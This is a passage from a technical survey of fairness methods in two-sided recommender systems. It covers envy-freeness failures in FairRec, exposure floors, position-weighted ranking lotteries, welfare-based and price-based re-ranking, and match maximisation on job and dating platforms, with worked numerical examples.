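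For the first $s$ rounds, Wes and Xia take popular products until none are left, while Yan takes all the specialist ones. After that, Xia takes the second copies of the specialist products, and Wes and Yan get the fillers.

Xia receives every product that Yan likes, while Yan receives only half of them. With lists of 20, Xia has 20 products that Yan likes and Yan has ten, so he would envy her unless he ignored at least ten of her products.

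FairRec harms Yan because it always gives him his favourite available product, even when that product will still be available later and his close second choice is about to run out. In the six-product example, if the platform had given Yan B instead of C in the first round, he would have received C in the second and ended up with B, C, D and F, worth 21 instead of 15. A platform that fills the lists itself could take scarcity into account, although nobody has proved that such a rule always gives EF1.

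The problem does not arise in the first phase if all customers rank the products alike, because the copies of each product then go to consecutive customers, who are all different. Nor does it arise there if each product has only one copy, since the first phase is then ordinary round robin.

### Why an earlier theorem does not help

Patro and colleagues cite Barman and Biswas (2018). *Fair Division Under Cardinality Constraints* proves that an EF1 allocation always exists when goods are sorted into categories and each agent can have only a limited number from each category. FairRec's rule against duplicates fits this model if the copies of each product form a category and the limit is one.

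Their algorithm, however, works differently from FairRec. It hands out items one category at a time, by round robin within each category. After each category, it removes any cycles of envy by passing bundles around them, as in the method of Lipton and colleagues. It then orders the agents so that each comes before everyone they envy, and uses this order for the next category.

The proof goes category by category. If Ann envies Bob after some category, she picks before him in the next one, so she likes her new goods at least as much as his, and her envy does not grow. If she does not envy him, the next category can create envy of at most one good. The limit never blocks a pick, because round robin within a category spreads its goods evenly. FairRec runs a single round robin over all the products, so the limit of one copy does block picks, as it did for Yan.

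The algorithm of Barman and Biswas could replace FairRec's first phase, but it does not limit how long each customer's list gets. Suppose Wes, Xia and Yan all value A at 10 and the other five products at 1 each. If the algorithm starts with A, Wes and Xia get the copies. Yan then envies both of them until the end, since the other products together are worth only 5. He therefore comes first for each remaining product and gets one copy each of B, C, D, E and F, which is five products for a list with four places. Wes and Xia share the other five copies, so their lists have four and three products.

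In *Unified Fair Allocation of Goods and Chores via Copies*, Gafni, Huang and colleagues (2021) study the same kind of problem, where goods have several copies and nobody can have two copies of the same good. They suggest setting aside the items that two people both have before comparing the rest, as with Xia and Yan above. This test is stricter than EF1 if the one item it ignores must also come from the rest.

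They also show that a stronger property, EFX, can be impossible in this setting. EFX requires that removing any good from another person's bundle, even the least valuable one, eliminates envy of that bundle. Suppose three people all value four goods at 1, 2, 3 and 9, and there are two copies of each good. One person has no copy of the best good, so their bundle is worth at most 6. Two people have the best good and two have the worst, so at least one person has both. Without the worst good, that person's bundle is still worth at least 9, so the person without the best good still envies it.

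### Possible repairs

The check that Payan and Zick added for reviewers also works in FairRec's first phase. It stops a customer from getting a product if that would break EF1 for another customer who has already tried to get that product.

In the example, the check stops Xia from getting C in the third round. Without A, her list would be B and C, which Yan values at 17, more than the 12 for Yan's own list of C and D. Xia gets F instead. In the fourth round, Wes takes the last copy of D, leaving only one copy each of C and F. Xia already has F, and the check blocks C again, so the procedure stops with three products each for Xia and Yan.

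If the platform then fills the lists as in FairRec's second phase, Xia gets C and Yan gets A. Yan now values his own list at 24 and Xia's list without A at 18, so the result is EF1. But F has only one viewer instead of two.

Filling the lists can itself break EF1, however. Suppose after the first phase, Ida has two products worth 5 each to her and two worth nothing, while Leo has four products worth 3 each to her. Her list is worth 10 to her and his is worth 9 without one product, so EF1 holds. Each then gets two more products. Leo gets two that Ida values at 5 each, and the best she can get are two worth 3 each. Her list is now worth 16 to her, while his is worth 22, or 17 without its best product, so EF1 no longer holds.

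Patro and colleagues also miss this possibility. They argue that each customer likes their own additions at least as much as another customer's, but the other customer's additions may be products that the first customer already has. Correcting the first phase is therefore not enough to prove EF1 for the final lists.

Xia could also give B to Yan in exchange for D. Yan would then have B, C, E and F, worth 20 to him, and he would value Xia's list without A at 13. All three lists would be EF1, and every product would keep two viewers. So the floor and EF1 are compatible in this example, but FairRec fails to find lists that satisfy both.

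Nobody has proved that the full exposure floor is always compatible with EF1 among customers. When $n$ divides $mk$, the full floor means every product has exactly $\ell$ viewers. Since producers don't care who their viewers are, the question becomes a special case of the open problem of whether a complete DEF1 matching always exists. Payan and Zick's conjecture that some sets of papers and reviewers have no complete EF1 assignment suggests the answer may be no.

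A platform can compute the lists and then test every pair of customers for EF1. The Google data have about 125 million pairs with 20 products to add up in each, which is a small computation. If some pairs fail, the platform can try swaps or lower the floor. Some floor will always pass the test, because at a floor of zero all customers get their favourite products and nobody envies anyone.

### FairRecPlus

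*Towards Fair Recommendation in Two-Sided Platforms* also introduces FairRecPlus, which removes envy cycles as Barman and Biswas do, but after every round instead of every category. Customers who envy others then go first in the next round. The second phase is the same as in FairRec.

This solves the original example. After the first round, Yan has C and envies Wes and Xia, who both have A. He goes first in the second round and gets B, and the final lists are EF1.

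The longer paper claims without proof that FairRecPlus keeps FairRec's guarantees, but a small change to the example breaks EF1 again. Suppose Yan values C at 10 and A at 9, with his other values unchanged. Nobody envies anybody after the first round, so the order can stay the same. Wes and Xia then take both copies of B, and Yan gets D.

Yan now envies both of them and goes first from here on, but A and B are gone and he already has C and D, so he gets E and F. His list is worth 16 to him. Xia again ends up with A, B, C and F, which are worth 28 to Yan, or 18 without C.

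FairRecPlus can also be much slower. Its running time is bounded by $O(m^4k+mnk)$, because finding and removing circles of envy takes up to $m^4$ steps per round. For the Google data with lists of 20, the first term is about $3\times10^{17}$, over a billion times the second. The actual running time may be far below this bound.

The gains were small. On the Google data with the simple score and half the full floor, the average customer got 98.41% of the relevance of their top-$k$ list, compared with 98.34% under FairRec. Average envy was lower, and results for producers were almost identical.

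When the published FairRecPlus pseudocode passes lists around a circle of customers, it does not update the record of which products each customer can still receive. An implementation that follows it exactly could therefore give a customer a product that is already in the list they took over.

### Tests on real data

Patro and colleagues compared FairRec with several other methods on the Google and Last.fm data, using lists of one to 20 products. The longer paper also compares FairRec with two published methods. Abdollahpouri and colleagues' method adds a bonus to the scores of little-seen producers. Sürer and colleagues' method maximises total relevance subject to a minimum exposure for each producer, but can only solve this problem approximately.

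| Method | Result for producers | Result for customers |
|---|---|---|
| Top-$k$ | Many far below the floor | Best possible lists |
| Random lists | Fairly equal exposure | Large losses, very uneven |
| Poorest-$k$ | All at the floor, most equal exposure | Large losses, very uneven |
| Half top-$k$, half random | Many below the floor | Moderate losses |
| Bonus for little-seen producers | Varies between datasets | Larger and more uneven losses than FairRec |
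| Approximate optimisation | Many slightly below the floor | Larger and more uneven losses than FairRec |
| FairRec | Nearly all at the floor | Close to top-$k$ |

On all three sets of scores, customers' average envy under FairRec was close to zero, the level under top-$k$. This is much better than the worst-case examples might suggest, but the average covers all pairs of customers, and neither version of the paper reports how many pairs break EF1. A few people with unusual tastes could be in Yan's position without visibly changing the average. The tests also measure customers' utility with the same predicted scores that FairRec uses to build the lists, so they can't show how real customers would respond.

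Patro and colleagues report that producers lose, on average, at most about 20% of their exposure compared with top-$k$. They calculate the percentage that each producer loses, count gains as zero, and average over all producers. Small businesses therefore count as much as popular ones, and the average is a poor measure of how many recommendations move from one producer to another.

We can estimate that number for the Google data with the factorisation scores. Under top-$k$, the less-seen half of the businesses gets 5% of the exposure. With lists of 20 and the full floor, at least 836 of the 855 businesses have 261 viewers or more, so the same half must get at least 47%. So more than two fifths of all recommendations move to that half. The most popular businesses lose the most. If the first phase allocates all its copies, only 285 places remain, so no business can have more than 546 viewers.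 A business that had 2,000 viewers under top-$k$ would lose almost three quarters of them.

### Lowering the floor

The longer paper varies $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 for lists of 20. As the floor rises, exposure becomes more equal, popular producers lose more of it, and customers' lists become slightly less relevant. Average envy hardly changes. At $\alpha = 1$, exposure is nearly as equal as under poorest-$k$.

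A moderate floor causes small average losses. On the Google data with the simple score, half the full floor is 130 viewers, and 99% of the businesses reached it. Customers' lists were on average 1.7% less relevant than their top-$k$ lists, and producers' average loss, measured as before, was 3.8%. A platform that wants to protect small producers without taking most of the audience from popular ones could reasonably start near this level.

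The longer paper also compares the lists after each phase. The first phase determines nearly all of the outcome for producers, and the second mainly improves customers' lists. That improvement is larger when the exposure floor is low, because the first phase leaves more places open. At the full floor in the Google data, the first phase alone determines almost every customer's list.

The floor can vary between businesses. In one experiment, it depended on a business's average rating, rounded down to a whole number of stars, with each star worth a fifth of the full floor. FairRec met these floors for all groups of businesses while keeping customers' lists close to top-$k$. But the rounding creates a large jump. A business rated 3.9 has a floor of about 157 viewers and one rated 4.0 has about 209, although a single review could account for the difference in rating. A floor that rises smoothly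 with the rating would avoid this.

FairRec treats every product as a separate producer, so a seller's total guaranteed exposure is proportional to the number of products they list. Patro and colleagues consider this proportionality fair, but it also rewards sellers for listing the same item twice under different names. A platform that guarantees minimum exposure therefore needs to detect duplicate listings or set the minimum per seller. The published method doesn't include a per-seller minimum, and FairRec would have to decide which of a seller's products to show to meet it.

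## Ranked lists: dividing attention between customers and producers

FairRec counts an appearance in twentieth place the same as one in first. But customers look mostly at the top of a list, so a product can be shown to its minimum number of customers and still go almost unnoticed. A platform therefore has to be fair in how it orders each list as well as in which products it includes.

### Why equal appearances can mean unequal exposure

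The weight $v_k$ of position $k$ is the share of customers who look at whatever is there. Platforms can measure these weights by tracking people's eyes or estimate them by swapping items between positions, according to *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019). Experiments on public data usually rely on a standard formula instead:

$$v_k=\frac{1}{\log_2(k+1)}.$$

Position k on a customer's list has weight 1/log₂(k + 1), which is 1, 0.63, 0.5 and 0.43 for the first four positions and 0.23 for the twentieth. A product's exposure is the sum of the weights of all the positions it occupies on customers' lists.

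Suppose three customers each see two of the products A, B and C:

| Customer | First place | Second place |
|---|---|---|
| Hal | A | B |
| Joy | A | C |
| Kit | B | C |

Every product appears twice, the highest minimum that FairRec could guarantee here. But A has an exposure of 2, B has 1.63 and C has 1.26. If Joy saw C before A, all three would have 1.63.

The gap can be much wider on long lists. In the Google data, the full floor was 261 viewers with lists of 20. At that floor, a business that always comes first would get an exposure of 261 and one that always comes last would get 59, while an equal division would give every business 92. If the platform sorts each list by relevance, the businesses included only because of the floor will tend to be at the bottom.

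The standard formula may even give low positions too much weight. It gives the fifth result a weight of 0.39, but *TFROM* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2021) cites research that people largely ignore that result. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) reports that researchers disagree about how much position matters. A platform should therefore measure its own weights before promising anyone a certain amount of exposure.

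### Lotteries over rankings

Two products can be equally relevant to a customer, but only one of them can come first. A platform can share the top place between them by choosing the order at random. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, describe such a lottery with a table of probabilities, in which $P_{jk}$ is the chance that product $j$ appears in position $k$. For example:

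| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Each row adds up to 1 because every product gets one position, and each column adds up to 1 because every position holds one product. The expected exposure of product $j$ is $\sum_k P_{jk}v_k$, which is 0.79 for A, 0.72 for B and 0.63 for C.

To turn the table into a lottery, we pick a ranking that uses only nonzero entries and give it a probability equal to the smallest entry it uses. We then subtract that probability from those entries and repeat. In this example, we get ABC with probability 0.5, BAC with 0.1, BCA with 0.2 and CAB with 0.2. The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem guarantees that this always works, and $n$ products never need more than $(n-1)^2+1$ rankings.

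Twenty products have about $2.4\times10^{18}$ possible rankings, but the table has only 400 probabilities, which makes the problem far smaller. The customer's expected utility and each product's exposure are linear in these probabilities, so a linear program can find the lottery with the highest expected utility among those that meet a given fairness condition.

The condition then holds on average over many draws. An employer who opens a list of job applicants once still sees one applicant at the top and another at the bottom, even though the applicants had fair chances. Singh and Joachims suggest tying the draw to the viewer's identity, so that someone who repeats a search sees the same order.

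On a platform with many customers, the fairness condition should apply to total exposure over all lists. Suppose half the customers love a jazz album and the other half love a metal album. Showing everyone their favourite first gives both albums equal exposure without making anyone's list worse. Requiring equal exposure within each list would put the album the customer likes less first half the time. Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance*, criticise earlier methods for this kind of waste.

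### Equal exposure or exposure in proportion to merit

Singh and Joachims use an example with six job applicants whose relevance to employers falls from 0.82 to 0.77 in steps of 0.01, with the three men scoring higher than the three women. The paper lists slightly different scores in different places, but these reproduce its results. Ranking by relevance gives the men an average exposure of 0.71 and the women 0.39, which is 45% less, although the women are only about 4% less relevant on average. Singh and Joachims report the gap as 30%, apparently because they subtracted one average from the other.

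Giving the two groups equal average exposure would lower employers' utility by only 0.4%. But if the women's relevance scores were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the same rule would lower it by about a fifth, because the rule ignores relevance.

The main alternative is to give exposure in proportion to merit, which usually means relevance. With the original scores, the men would get about 4% more exposure than the women. Proportional exposure avoids large losses for employers when relevance differs a lot, and it stops a tiny lead in relevance from becoming a large lead in exposure. *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020) adds that giving comparable exposure to comparable items prevents feedback loops in which popular items keep getting more popular.

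However, strict proportionality is not always possible. With the low scores, the men would need about 40 times as much exposure as the women, but even putting all three men first gives them only 1.8 times as much. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* therefore uses a one-sided rule that only stops the more relevant side from getting more than its proportional share.

Both rules compare group averages, so the best man can still get much more exposure than the third-best man unless the designer treats each applicant as a group of one.

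There are also good arguments for equal exposure. A click requires someone to see the product and find it relevant, so expected clicks are exposure times relevance. A product that is twice as relevant as another already gets twice as many expected clicks when their exposure is equal, and it gets four times as many when exposure is proportional to relevance.

Merit is also hard to define and measure. *Fairness in Ranking* notes that its meaning depends on a person's view of equal opportunity, and *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (2021) starts from the fact that whoever makes the ranking has only partial evidence of merit. Patro and colleagues ignored relevance on the producers' side partly for this reason.

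Proportional exposure can even be bad for both sides, as Do and colleagues prove. For example, suppose Nina, Otto and Pia each see one product. Nina values A at 1, Otto values B at 1, and Pia values C at 1. Otto and Pia also value A at 0.5, and all other values are 0. Showing everyone their favourite gives each product one viewer and each person the most value possible.

The customers' values for A add up to 2, while those for B and C add up to 1 each. Proportional exposure would therefore give A an average of 1.5 viewers, and B and C 0.75 each. The platform would have to show A to Otto and Pia a quarter of the time, which lowers their utility from 1 to 0.875 each and also makes exposure less equal. With many more products like B and C, the loss approaches a sixth of customers' total utility.

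A platform loses little by aiming for equal exposure if its relevance scores are unreliable or its products are about equally relevant. If relevance differs greatly, the platform needs either a rule that allocates exposure by merit or a way to weigh producers' gains against customers' losses.

### Maximising the welfare of both sides

Do and colleagues provide such a way, starting with a definition of wasteful outcomes. They sort the utilities on one side from lowest to highest and add them up one by one. Utilities of 2, 5 and 5 give running totals of 2, 7 and 12, while 3, 4 and 5 give 3, 7 and 12. The second outcome Lorenz-dominates the first because none of its running totals is lower and at least one is higher.

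An outcome is Lorenz-efficient if no other possible outcome dominates it on one side while being at least as good, by the same test, on the other. This rules out outcomes that achieve equality by making some people worse off without benefiting anyone. For example, utilities of 3, 4 and 5 dominate utilities of 3, 3 and 3, because their running totals are 3, 7 and 12 rather than 3, 6 and 9.

To find efficient outcomes, Do and colleagues maximise

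$$W=(1-\lambda)\sum_{i}\psi(u_i,\alpha_1)+\lambda\sum_{j}\psi(e_j,\alpha_2),$$

where $u_i$ is customer $i$'s utility, $e_j$ is product $j$'s exposure, and

$$\psi(x,\alpha)=\begin{cases}x^{\alpha}&\alpha>0\\ \log x&\alpha=0\\ -x^{\alpha}&\alpha<0.\end{cases}$$

Raising $\lambda$ gives producers more weight relative to customers. Lowering $\alpha_1$ gives more priority to the worst-off customers, and lowering $\alpha_2$ does the same for products. When $\alpha=1$ for a group, only that group's total utility matters. When $\alpha=0$, a small gain for someone with a utility of 10 counts ten times as much as the same gain for someone with 100. Setting $\alpha_1=\alpha_2=0$ and $\lambda=1/2$ is equivalent to maximising Nash welfare. As $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ both fall towards minus infinity, the outcome approaches leximin. The result is always Lorenz-efficient if $\lambda$ is strictly between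 0 and 1 and both $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are below 1.

Solving this directly would need a variable for every combination of customer, product and position, or about 12 billion for 1,900 customers and 2,500 artists. Do and colleagues instead use the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which improves the lists in rounds:

1. Start by ranking each customer's products by relevance.
2. Compute every customer's utility and every product's exposure.
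3. Give product $j$ a new score for customer $i$,
$$(1-\lambda)\,\psi'(u_i,\alpha_1)\,\mu_{ij}+\lambda\,\psi'(e_j,\alpha_2),$$
where $\mu_{ij}$ is its relevance and $\psi'$ is the slope of $\psi$. Sort each customer's products by these scores.
4. In round $t$, give the new rankings a probability of $2/(t+2)$ in the lottery and scale down the old ones to make room. Then return to step 2.

Suppose again that there are three customers, Hal, Joy and Kit, and that each values their first product at 5, their second at 4 and the one missing from their list at 1. Take $\lambda=1/2$ and $\alpha_1=\alpha_2=0$. Joy's utility is $5+0.63\times4=7.52$. Without the common factor of 1/2, A's new score for her is $5/7.52+1/2=1.16$ and C's is $4/7.52+1/1.26=1.32$, so C moves to the top of her new ranking. C also moves ahead of B for Kit.

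After the first round, A, B and C have exposures of 1.75, 1.38 and 1.75. B is now behind, so it moves up in the next round, and the exposures become 1.69, 1.69 and 1.51. The gap between the highest and lowest has shrunk from 0.74 to 0.18.

Each round needs one sort per customer, and after $t$ rounds the shortfall from the best possible welfare has shrunk at least as fast as $1/t$. But the method needs every customer's relevance scores in advance, so it suits a weekly email better than a shop where customers arrive all day.

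Do and colleagues tested the welfare method on Last.fm music data with 1,900 users and the 2,500 most popular artists. They measured inequality between artists by the Gini index, which is 0 when all artists have the same exposure and close to 1 when one artist has nearly all of it. At Gini values of 0.5 or less, the method gave users more total utility than FairRec, equal exposure or proportional exposure. With $\alpha_1=0$, the worst-off tenth and quarter of users did about as well as under FairRec, and total user utility was higher.

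The ranking of methods depends on the measure, however. When Do and colleagues measured inequality by the standard deviation, the equal-exposure method performed best because it minimises that quantity. Their tests also treat predicted relevance as true relevance. Their method adds up different people's utilities, so a given score has to mean the same thing for everyone, which may not be true of scores based on clicks and likes.

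### Re-ranking with quotas, quality limits and penalties

Many platforms would rather adjust their existing lists than replace their ranking method. TFROM adjusts lists by giving each producer, who may own several products, an exposure quota. It computes the total exposure on all lists and divides it among producers according to either how many products each has or the total relevance of those products.

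It then fills the first position on every list, then the second, and so on. Each customer gets the most relevant product whose producer still has room in its quota. It fills any remaining gaps with products from the producers with the least exposure.

For Hal, Joy and Kit, each product's quota is 1.63. Hal gets A first. Putting A first again would exceed its quota, so Joy gets C first and Kit gets B first. In second place, Hal gets B, Joy gets A and Kit gets C, so every product meets its quota exactly. Hal and Kit get their best lists. Only Joy loses, with a list worth about 5% less to her than her best one.

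Before filling each position, TFROM sorts customers by how well they have done so far, which is meant to spread such losses evenly. But the published procedure serves the best-off customers first, so those who have lost least choose while the quotas have the most room. Anyone who implements it should probably reverse the order.

TFROM is fast because, for each position, it sorts the customers and goes through each customer's products at most once, plus a pass to fill the gaps. An online version updates the quotas with each request. Neither version guarantees that producers reach their quotas or that any particular list stays good.

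Wu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *FairSort*, guarantee the quality of each list. They measure it by NDCG, the position-weighted relevance of the list divided by that of the customer's best possible list. FairSort gives products of underexposed producers a positive "lift" and products of overexposed producers a negative one, then sorts by

$$\text{relevance}+\lambda\times\text{lift}.$$

Raising $\lambda$ never improves a list's quality, because the sorting then puts more weight on lift and less on relevance. FairSort can therefore use binary search to find, for each list, a $\lambda$ that lowers NDCG to a chosen minimum, such as 0.9.

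In an online test on flight bookings from the travel company Ctrip, none of FairSort's 38,140 lists fell below an NDCG of 0.85, while about 24% of TFROM's lists did with quotas based on relevance. In the Google data, 70% of TFROM's lists fell below that level and all of FairSort's stayed above it.

But FairSort tends to leave lists close to the limit. In the Google data, 33,267 of 33,350 lists ended up between 0.85 and 0.9. The limit also restricts what producers can gain, and neither method stopped inequality between businesses from growing as requests arrived. FairSort needs to sort each customer's products several times, which takes little enough computation to do on request.

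Rahmani, Naghiaei and Deldjoo (2024), in *A Personalized Framework for Consumer and Producer Group Fairness Optimization*, compare groups instead of individuals. Their method, CP-FairRank, maximises

$$\text{total relevance}-\lambda_1\,\mathrm{DCF}-\lambda_2\,\mathrm{DPF}.$$

DCF is the difference in recommendation quality between an advantaged group of customers and the rest. DPF is the difference in exposure between popular products and the rest. In one set-up, the advantaged customers are the most active 5%, and the popular products are the top 20%. That set-up measures a product's exposure by how often it appears in the lists, regardless of its position.

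Both differences are sums over individual recommendations, so each possible recommendation gets a fixed bonus or penalty. The platform adds these to the relevance scores and sorts each list once, which makes this one of the fastest methods.

Because DCF and DPF can be negative, the method's objective can keep improving after two groups are equal, as the advantaged group falls below the other. In one Last.fm test, popular artists' share of the places fell from 78% to 38%. The NDCG of users with mainstream tastes fell from 0.078 to 0.011, while that of other users rose only from 0.050 to 0.056. The paper's summary measure counts lower values as fairer even when they are negative, so this result appears as a 149% improvement. Penalising the size of the gap, whichever group is ahead, would avoid rewarding such reversals.

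In milder cases the method works as intended. For one model on Epinions, a product review site, the method reduced the gap between popular and other products from 0.838 to 0.789, while overall NDCG fell only slightly, from 0.0444 to 0.0439.

### Pricing exposure as customers arrive

An online shop has to fill each list before it knows who will come next. Several methods handle this by giving each producer a penalty, which they subtract from the relevance scores of its products. Suppose a customer's relevance scores are 0.9 for a large brand's product and 0.8 for a small brand's. If the large brand's penalty is 0.15 and the small brand's is zero, the small brand's product ranks higher.

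Xu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *P-MMF*, derive such prices from an optimisation problem. For a period with $T$ customers, P-MMF tries to maximise

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\text{relevance of customer }t\text{'s list})+\lambda\min_p\frac{e_p}{\gamma_p},$$

where $e_p$ is the number of places producer $p$ gets and $\gamma_p$ is its weight. The weight is also a ceiling, so a producer that reaches it gets no more places in that period. All prices start at zero. A producer's price rises when it gets places and falls when it gets fewer than its target, and a negative price acts as a bonus.

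P-MMF scales well because its prices come from the dual problem, which has one variable for each producer. On Yelp data, it took 17 to 40 milliseconds per customer, and the time barely changed as the number of products grew to 200,000.

Xu, Shen and colleagues show that its expected regret, meaning how much worse it does than a planner who knows all the customers in advance, grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt T$ over $T$ customers. The regret per customer therefore shrinks as $T$ grows, provided that the kinds of customers who come do not change. *LTP-MMF* (2023) applies the same price rule on platforms where past recommendations influence future relevance scores.

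P-MMF beat FairRec, the welfare method and several others in all 12 comparisons on four datasets, usually scoring 1 to 2% higher than the next best method. But Xu, Shen and colleagues scored every method by P-MMF's objective, which FairRec is not designed to maximise.

The set-up also limits what these results show about small businesses, because the "producers" in the Yelp data were 23 cities. A small restaurant could remain invisible even if its city did well. The ceilings were only about 4% above each city's proportional share of places, so much of the equality in these tests may come from the ceilings rather than the prices.

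*The Attention Market* (Xu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) gives this kind of price an economic interpretation. Customers have a limited amount of attention, and they spend less of it on a producer when the price is higher. Producers want to attract more attention when its price is higher, but pay a tax that depends on how much they already have. At the price where supply equals demand, overexposed producers in effect pay a tax that subsidises the others. The platform computes the prices itself, so no actual trading takes place.

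ManifoldRank uses a simple formula to calculate each price from the relevance the producer has accumulated so far. Two parameters set how strongly the tax redistributes. The method also sets higher prices for customers with varied tastes, because they lose little from a substitute, and lower prices for customers who like only a few things.

Xu, Mo and colleagues compared ManifoldRank with five other online methods on seven datasets, using three measures of fairness to producers and two list lengths. All methods had to keep at least 99% of the original recommendation quality. ManifoldRank came first in 41 of the 42 comparisons. However, the researchers acknowledge that the adjustment for customers is a rule of thumb. The equilibrium theorems do not cover it.

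### How these methods compare with a floor

Most of these methods improve an overall score, whereas a floor promises something to each producer. The table shows how they differ.

| Method | Timing | Promise to producers | Promise to customers | Position weights for producers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairRec | All lists at once | Minimum number of viewers for nearly all | None that holds in general | No |
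| Welfare method | All lists at once | No dominated outcome | No dominated outcome | Yes |
| TFROM | At once or on request | None, but aims for quotas | None, but aims for equal losses | Yes |
| FairSort | At once or on request | None, but aims for quotas | Minimum quality for every list | Yes |
| CP-FairRank | All lists at once | None for individuals | None for individuals | No |
| P-MMF | On request | Close to the best trade-off for the worst-off producer | Only through total relevance | No |
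| ManifoldRank | On request | None | None | No |

A floor on exposure is easier to explain and check than the other guarantees, because a shop owner can count viewers but cannot tell whether an outcome is Lorenz-efficient. Online platforms can also use floors. For example, FairSync, one of the methods that Xu, Mo and colleagues tested, aims to guarantee every group of products a minimum exposure as customers arrive.

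The drawback of a fixed floor is that it applies however much customers lose. The welfare method gives a product more exposure only while the gain outweighs the loss to customers. A platform can combine the two approaches by running the welfare method and then lowering $\alpha_2$ or raising $\lambda$ until the lowest exposure is high enough.

Guaranteeing producers a minimum exposure and customers a minimum quality at the same time is harder. Suppose three customers see two products each, and all of them want only A. Equal exposure would give A, B and C 1.63 each. But if every customer's NDCG must be at least 0.85, A needs an exposure of at least $3\times0.85=2.55$. Total exposure is 4.89, so B and C can have at most 1.17 each. A platform that wants to promise both minimums should first calculate the highest exposure floor compatible with the quality minimum, and recalculate it when customers'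 tastes change.

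## Recommending people to each other

On a dating app or a job site, both sides must agree to a match, and exposure is worth little to the person recommended unless it leads to one. Too much exposure can also be a problem, because an employer can read only a limited number of applications. Researchers call systems for such platforms reciprocal recommender systems.

### The expected number of matches

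*Optimizing Rankings for Recommendation in Matching Markets* (Su, Bayoumi and Joachims, 2021) sets out the standard model, with job seekers and employers as the example:

1. Each job seeker sees a ranked list of employers and looks at position $k$ with probability $v_k$, the position weight from the previous section.
2. If job seeker $i$ looks at employer $j$, they apply with probability $p_{ij}$.
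3. Each employer sees its applicants, ranked by how much it likes them, and reads the application in position $k$ with probability $v_k$.
4. If employer $j$ reads $i$'s application, it accepts with probability $q_{ji}$.

If $j$ is in position $k$ on $i$'s list, the probability that they match is

$$v_k\,p_{ij}\times \mathbb{E}[v_R]\,q_{ji},$$

where $R$ is $i$'s rank among the people who apply to $j$. The expected number of matches is the sum of these probabilities over all pairs. Other people's lists affect $i$ only through $R$.

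Suppose Gus and Fay are looking for work, and A and B are the only employers. Everyone always looks at the first position in a list, and looks at the second position half the time. If Gus and Fay look at A, they always apply, and if they look at B, they apply with probability 0.9. Both employers accept Gus with probability 0.9 and Fay with probability 0.8 once they read the application.

The usual method ranks by predicted mutual interest, $p_{ij}q_{ji}$. Gus scores 0.9 with A and 0.81 with B, and Fay scores 0.8 with A and 0.72 with B, so both see A first. Both apply to A, which always reads Gus's application and reads Fay's half the time. A therefore matches with Gus with probability 0.9 and with Fay with probability $0.5\times0.8=0.4$.

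Each of them applies to B with probability $0.5\times0.9=0.45$. Gus always ranks first in B's ranking, so he matches with probability $0.45\times0.9=0.405$. Fay ranks second if Gus has applied, so B reads her application with probability $0.55+0.45\times0.5=0.775$, and she matches with probability $0.45\times0.775\times0.8=0.279$.

| | Gus and A | Gus and B | Fay and A | Fay and B | Expected matches |
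|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both see A first | 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.4 | 0.279 | 1.984 |
| Fay sees B first | 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.2 | 0.558 | 2.063 |

Moving B to the top of Fay's list raises her expected matches from 0.679 to 0.758 without lowering Gus's. When her list was ranked by mutual interest, the top employer was one that would always read Gus's application before hers.

The loss can be much larger. Suppose each of 100 job seekers would certainly apply to one famous employer if shown it, and would apply to any of 99 others with probability 0.99. Job seekers look only at the first employer on their list, and each employer accepts its best applicant and considers no others. Ranking by mutual interest puts the famous employer first for everyone and produces one match, while sending one job seeker to each employer produces about 99. Su and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of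 matches lost by ranking on job seekers' own interest grows at least in proportion to the size of the market.

### Lists that avoid the crowd

Su and colleagues choose everyone's lists together to maximise the expected number of matches. This number is hard to optimise exactly because the random rank $R$ depends on everyone who might apply, so they replace $R$ with its average. For the usual position weights, this approximation never overstates the expected number of matches. Like Do and colleagues, they then use the Frank-Wolfe algorithm to find the best lottery over lists.

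The method was tested on 925 participants in a computer science conference who were looking for people to meet, and on 500 men and 500 women from the dating site Libimseti. The table shows the expected matches under the model.

| Ranking | Conference | Dating site |
|---|---|---|
| By the viewer's own interest | 604 | 844 |
| By mutual interest | 764 | 957 |
| Lists chosen together | 824 | 1,199 |

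In simulations, choosing the lists together gives 8% more matches than mutual interest at the conference and 25% more on the dating site. Crowding also affects real markets. *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (2026) cites a large trial of online job search advice in which the gains in employment and earnings shrank as more people received it.

The method needs more than ten hours for a market with 100 employers and 150 job seekers, according to *MODE* (Tomita, 2026). MODE takes a few seconds. It uses everyone's current lists to calculate how likely each employer is to read each person's application, sorts each person's list by $p_{ij}\,q_{ji}\,\mathbb{E}[v_R]$, and repeats both steps until the lists stop changing.

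In the example, Fay's score is 0.4 for A and 0.558 for B, so B moves to the top of her list. Gus's list stays the same, and the procedure stops. Nobody would now get more matches if only their own list changed. Tomita argues that this matters because people can see their own list and will resent one that serves other people's interests.

The procedure doesn't always converge, and in simulations about 10% of job seekers ended up with a list that could be slightly better for them. On data from a dating platform with about 1,000 users on each side, MODE produced over 10% more expected matches than the other fast methods, including ranking by mutual interest.

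### Envy over places on other people's lists

Maximising the number of matches does not determine who gets them. Tomita and Yokoyama (2026) apply fair division to this problem in *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems*. In their model, people on each side see lists of people on the other side, and two people match if each applies to the other. The platform divides *opportunities*, which are the places a person occupies on the other side's lists. A person envies someone on their own side if they would expect more matches with that person's places. Lists are doubly envy-free if nobody on either side envies anyone.

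As with splitting time between partners, giving everyone the same chance of every place on a list removes all envy but may lead to fewer matches. Suppose Abe and Cal both want to match with Eve, who always looks at the first place on her list and looks at the second place with probability 0.5. If she looks at them, she accepts Abe with probability 1 and Cal with probability 0.9.

- With Abe first, the expected number of matches is $1+0.45=1.45$. Cal envies Abe, because Abe's place would give him 0.9 instead of 0.45.
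- With a coin toss for first place, the expected number is $0.75+0.675=1.425$, and nobody envies anybody.

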